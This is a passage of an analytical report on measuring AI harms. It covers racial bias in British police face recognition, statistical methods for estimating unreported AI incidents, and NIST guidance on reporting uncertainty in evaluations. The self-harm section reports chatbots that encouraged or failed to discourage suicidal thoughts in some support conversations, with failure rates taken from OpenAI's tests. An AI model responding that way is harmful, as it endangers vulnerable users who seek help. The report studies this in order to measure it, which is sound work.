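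The 56% and 14% figures include wrong leads as well as right ones, so the software may have lost much less than three-quarters of its value. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If police pictures were like the test photographs, at most about 15% of searches would have returned the correct match before the change, and about 14% afterwards. About 41 of the 42 percentage points lost would then have been searches that returned only the wrong people.

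Police pictures are often much worse than the test photographs, which were mostly sharp and taken from the front. A blurred CCTV image gets a lower score even when the match is correct, so a high threshold would discard more correct matches than it did in the laboratory. The inspection confirmed that successful matches fell along with false ones. The forces therefore had a valid complaint, but 56% and 14% were poor measures of the problem because neither figure separates correct leads from wrong ones.

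Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's face recognition trials, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and said wrong matches also waste police time.

The strength of the police case depends on how well officers check the candidates, which the laboratory did not test. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined these checks in its November 2026 report. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the software. Only two forces had audited the correct number of searches. A match does not meet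 the legal standard for identifying somebody, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey got this wrong or were unsure.

Checks on face recognition matches can fail. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after its software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited (New Statesman, *Who polices policing AI?*, 2026). This case alone cannot show whether the difference in accuracy between ethnic groups played a part, and the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The police council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, but that count includes only mistakes that forces noticed and reported.

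### Small groups and disputed categories

Splitting the results by ethnic group and sex leaves fewer people in each group. The false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The interval would be half as wide if the laboratory's roughly 590 searches for Black women had been independent. But they came from only 60 women, and a woman whose face resembles someone in the database will tend to cause false matches in many of her photographs. Taking more pictures of the same women would therefore narrow the interval much less than recruiting more women.

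Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. The white women's rate seems to come from a single false match in about 800 searches, so the true ratio could be as low as about 15 or well over 1,000. The disparity is beyond reasonable doubt, but its size is much less certain than "100 times" suggests.

Two tests of the same system can also differ on whether a gap between groups is statistically significant. Essex Police used live face recognition from the company Corsight to scan passers-by. In March 2026 a Cambridge University study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. The National Physical Laboratory also found that it identified Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant, according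 to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Both tests found a difference in the same direction, and the second result does not show that the system was equally accurate for all groups.

Comparing more groups also produces more spurious differences. If a laboratory compares 20 pairs of groups that do not differ, on average one pair will appear significantly different at the usual 5% level. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged this but made no correction, because stricter tests are more likely to miss real differences. Its main finding about false positives would easily remain significant after a correction. Its finding that the software misses Black people more often than white people at a threshold of 0.90 is much closer to the 5% cutoff (p = 0.033).

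The ethnic categories are debatable. The laboratory used self-reported ethnicity, and its "Asian" category combined Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people with others. It also tested 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity but published no separate rates for them, which would have been very uncertain for such a small group.

The US standards agency NIST instead compares false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth, which would put a London-born man of Nigerian descent in the same group as a white man born there. But NIST's 2019 study, the first to examine demographic differences in searches of a database, used a far larger sample of 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, so chance affects its results much less.

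NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers comparisons between two photographs, fixes one threshold for each algorithm that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST then measures how often the algorithm confuses two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It explains that false matches occur even in pristine images, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Better cameras alone would therefore not remove the disparity.

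A good result in NIST's tests is useful to a police force only if the force runs the version NIST tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the British police's version in 2020 and has updated the product several times since, and that NIST's tests have recorded improvements.

### The regulator, the replacement and the planned law

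Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before the test results came out. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity. In August 2026, after auditing five forces that use face recognition, it reported that they still needed significant improvements in data protection (ICO, *Facial recognition in policing*).

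The Home Office responded to the test results by asking for the inspection and choosing new software from Idemia. The police reissued their guidance on checking matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same 401 people, the new software made no errors for any group over a wide range of thresholds. Differences reappeared outside that range, and at a very high threshold the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

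The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as proven to be "without bias", which goes beyond the evidence. Even if every search had been independent, a true false positive rate of 0.5% for Black women would have produced no errors in the test about one time in 20. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, and each additional face is another chance of a false match. The new software is very probably much better than the current software, but the police will need to test it on CCTV images and at the setting they use.

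Forces will be able to adopt the new software from 2027. Until then they are using the old software, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that they are running it at settings more likely to misidentify women, Black people and Asian people. The government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The inspectors also want national requirements, by the end of 2027, for the data that forces keep on their searches. If those data include how many candidates turned out to be the right person, the police will be able to show how many correct matches they would lose by raising the threshold.

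## Estimating exposure and unreported harm

A police force that records how many face recognition candidates turn out to be the right person can calculate its error rate from its own files. For most AI harms nobody keeps such records, so analysts have to estimate the exposure and unreported harm that the counts leave out. Several methods can help, but each uses an assumption in place of the missing data.

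### Choosing a denominator

The same count of harms can give very different rates, depending on what the analyst divides by. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three possible denominators for AI in medicine. Suppose a hospital records 40 cases in a year in which AI contributed to harming a patient.

| Denominator | What it includes | Number in the year | Harms per 10,000 |
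|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Every prediction, score or flag, even if nobody sees it | 10,000,000 | 0.04 |
| AI-assisted decision | Every AI recommendation that a clinician responds to | 200,000 | 2 |
| Patient encounter | Every visit or stay in which any AI was active | 50,000 | 8 |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest. Two of the rates can also fall without any patient being safer. If the hospital ran its models four times as often, the rate per output would drop by 75%. If it introduced AI note-taking in another 50,000 encounters, the rate per encounter would halve.

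The rate per decision is the most useful for a regulator, because it covers the moments when AI can change a patient's care. Most hospitals can't calculate it yet, because few electronic health records flag the decisions that AI informed. Santoro thinks better logging could fix this, but warns that even a good rate would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require comparing outcomes with those of care given without AI. He also wants hospitals to break the rate down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

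When no one records how often tools are used, analysts rely on proxies. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers gave eight tools on the software site GitHub. After adjustment for stars and media attention, the risk appears to jump in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The evidence for this date is weak because stars measure programmers' interest and don't capture use by fraudsters who rely on ready-made websites.

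### The SORT method

Lin and colleagues treat exposure as part of an evaluation's question instead of correcting for it afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues build this into a method called SORT, in which the analyst must write a question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For medical AI, the analyst would have to state in the question whether the opportunities are outputs, decisions or encounters.

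The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The method ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources and proxies.
3. Experts agree on a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The two trends place the harm in one of four trajectories.

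| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" can be misleading as a label, because total harm may still be growing if use grows fast enough.

Analysts can decline to classify a trend when they lack exposure data. For wrongful arrests after face recognition searches in the United States, matching entries in the AI Incident Database represented 6 harms in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each of those years. Mengesha and colleagues called the trend unclassifiable because nobody tracks how many searches state and local police run.

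They were less cautious about automated vehicles. They estimated that crash reports fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, and gave the mitigating trajectory a weight of 91%. But the method assumes that reporting practices stayed constant. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which probably explains part of the fall.

### The self-harm estimate, step by step

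The best-developed example asks in how many conversations chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who were seeking support. No source answers this directly, so the estimate is a chain of proxies:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, and taking the 18% of its users who are American, gives 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
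3. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of conversations that went badly at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

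The rate therefore fell from 60% (2.4 ÷ 4) to 33% (4 ÷ 12). To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those limits and classified each draw. In the published result, 58.6% of draws were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

Those figures are more cautious than ordinary probabilities. By the paper's formulas, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and stays roughly flat in the rest. The method then subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the difference (69% using unrounded figures) as classifiable, and splits it between the two trajectories in the ratio 82 to 14.

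### Testing the result

The user numbers look too high. The same paper puts the number of American adults online at about 249 million, so 243 million weekly chatbot users would be nearly all of them. Scaling up by traffic share counts someone who uses three chatbots as three people. This hardly affects the rate, because the overcount raises the estimates of both harm and exposure. It does affect the claim that total harm rose, which holds only if relevant conversations grew by a factor of more than 1.8; the estimated growth is threefold.

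The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from step 4. If the failure rate had stayed at 60%, the estimate for 2025 would be 7.2 million bad conversations instead of 4 million. The failure rates come from OpenAI's own tests, and the estimate applies them to every chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company chose test conversations that were likely to make models fail, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The 60% rate is therefore probably much too high for ordinary conversations. If the true rates were a tenth as large in both years, the trend would be the same, but there would be 400,000 bad conversations in 2025.

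The size of the improvement also depends on the test. A drop in the failure rate from 60% to 8% means 87% fewer failures, but clinicians who compared answers from GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5 found only 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on two other self-harm tests, and its scores imply 47% and 44% fewer failures for the October version. Scores on OpenAI's main automated test imply 61% fewer failures for the same two versions.

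Rerunning the published formulas with less favorable assumptions gives the following approximate results.

| Assumption about 2025 | Share that went badly | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Other companies' chatbots did not improve | 43% | 33% | 56% | 12% |
| All chatbots improved, but only as much as clinicians found | 46% | 24% | 65% | 11% |
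| Only ChatGPT improved, and only as much as clinicians found | 51% | 14% | 78% | 8% |

In every row, harm per conversation is still more likely to have fallen than risen. OpenAI also estimates that failures in live self-harm conversations dropped by 65%. This is better evidence of real improvement than any of the tests, although the company has not published the underlying rates. The last row is pessimistic, since other companies may well have improved too. But the choice of assumption matters more than the random error the classifier was built to handle, and under three of the four assumptions the method would mostly abstain.

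### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from every list by looking at how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula:

**total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both**

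Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The first database contains 30 of the second one's 150, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. Together the databases contain 320, so 680 would be missing from both. The 95% interval for the total, counting only sampling error, is roughly 700 to 1,260.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is false for databases that draw on the same news. Neither database could include an incident that never reached the press, so the 1,000 would estimate only the number of incidents the press reported.

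Statisticians describe the dependence between two incident lists, A and B, with an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on list B for incidents on list A divided by the same odds for incidents not on list A.

| Odds ratio | Incidents missing from both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 680 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 2,040 | 2,360 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 3,720 |

All four rows fit the same counts of 200, 150 and 30, so an analyst with only two lists cannot tell which row is right. Poor matching inflates the estimate. If an analyst missed 10 of the 30 matches between the lists, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. This is a serious risk with the OECD monitor, which often splits one event into several entries.

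No published study appears to have used capture-recapture on AI incident data. Researchers have used it to estimate opiate use in Dublin, road deaths in developing countries and the completeness of cancer registers, according to the references in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020). *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for dependence between lists and for some people being more likely to be captured than others.

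The closest model for estimating unreported AI harm may be *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026). It uses several reporting systems to estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them. AI databases need the same two estimates, because one entry can represent one victim or thousands. Sources that harms reach by different routes, such as coroners' records and companies' safety logs, would be much better for this than the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor.

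### Audits and surveys

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by checking a random sample of its own records, but this is difficult because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a company has a million conversations and its software flags 2,000 as possibly involving self-harm. Reviewers read 400 of the flagged conversations and find that 60% actually involve self-harm, which implies about 1,200 among all those flagged. They also read 5,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one more.

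The one case found in the unflagged sample implies about 200 missed conversations, but it is compatible with 5 to 1,100. The total could therefore be from about 1,200 to 2,300. Skipping the unflagged sample would save most of the work, but the estimate would then exclude every conversation the software missed.

Reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses. If reviewers misjudged 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, they would measure a true fall in the failure rate from 20% to 5% as a fall from 26% to 14%.

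Surveys can capture harms that no company or database has recorded. Mengesha and colleagues use survey data to estimate how many Americans lost money to "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about it in 2024. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. That rate implies roughly 20 victims for every complaint, or about 850,000 in total.

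The multiplier is probably much too large here. The complaints involved losses of $5.8 billion, or about $138,000 each, and someone who loses that much is more likely to complain than someone cheated out of $50. If all 850,000 had lost as much, the total would be about $117 billion. A survey of investment fraud victims would give a better multiplier than a survey of fraud in general.

Surveys work badly for rare harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, a survey of 10,000 people will find about one victim. If 1 respondent in 200 misreads the question and wrongly answers yes, the survey will also collect 50 false reports. Surveys also miss people who don't know that AI harmed them.

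### How public health agencies judge a reporting system

Disease reports have the same gaps as AI incident reports, so public health agencies judge a surveillance system partly by its completeness (the share of cases it detects), timeliness (how soon it detects them) and representativeness (whether the cases it detects resemble the ones it misses).

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the AI Incident Database with collision reports in California, where companies testing automated vehicles must report collisions within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 vehicle incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The monthly correlation between the two series was 0.12, and allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. A statistical search found three turning points in the database and five in the state's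 reports, and only two matched.

Counts between 0 and 4 vary a lot by chance, so some of the weak correlation would appear even if the database caught a constant share. Comparing yearly totals would be fairer. The missed turning points are still a concern for methods like SORT, which rely on the share staying constant.

Reporting delays vary by type of harm. Vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Counts for the latest months will therefore make vehicles look safer than they are. Analysts can correct for this if delays are stable. For example, if 60% of incidents are usually reported within three months, a quarter with 60 entries at that point will probably end up with about 100.

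### What the methods cost

| Method | Who supplies the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct denominator | Hospitals, platforms and other operators, from their logs | Changing record systems; little after that |
| SORT | Public databases, surveys and company disclosures | One to two hours of an analyst's time per question |
| Capture-recapture | At least two organisations with separate lists | Matching entries; the OECD monitor lets users download only 100 at a time |
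| Audit of a sample | The company that holds the records | Expert reviewers; the example above would take 450 hours at five minutes per conversation |
| Survey | The public, through a statistics agency or pollster | Very large samples for rare harms |

The cheapest methods rely most on assumptions. Auditing a sample of conversations at each of the main chatbot companies would remove three-quarters of the uncertainty in the self-harm example, but the companies would have to agree to publish the results. As of May 2026, Google had not even released the share of Gemini users who have conversations involving self-harm.

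Three-quarters of the variance in the published trend comes from the two harm estimates, which audits would replace. The rest comes from the exposure estimates.

### Official guidance on stating uncertainty

Official work in 2026 has concentrated on test scores, where uncertainty is easier to calculate than it is for incidents. In January NIST, the US standards agency, published draft voluntary practices for benchmark testing, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It took comments until 31 March. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to draw conclusions from a score beyond what the benchmark covers.

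A February report, summarised in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the test includes only some of those questions.

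If model A always answers 176 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly and model B always answers 180 correctly, B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher. But if B correctly answers 8 questions that A misses, and A correctly answers 4 that B misses, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time. A company that claims B is better at graduate-level science is making a claim about generalized accuracy, which these scores don't support.

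NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 AI models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The statistical model needs more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

 

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It tells outside evaluators to report uncertainty, run each question several times and check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. It also tells them to adjust prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results only on another, typically 20–30% of the questions.

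That split prevents evaluators from tuning their prompts to the questions that count toward the score, but it widens the confidence interval. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, so a score of 87% would have a margin of error of about 9 points instead of 5. The guidance allows other proportions and advises evaluators to weigh precision against cost, but it does not specify what those with little money should do first or cover how to interpret results.

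Officials have done less on incidents and other evidence from real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report from March, Rao, Keller and colleagues used three workshops and a literature review to identify gaps in monitoring, and left the solutions to later research. In August NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.
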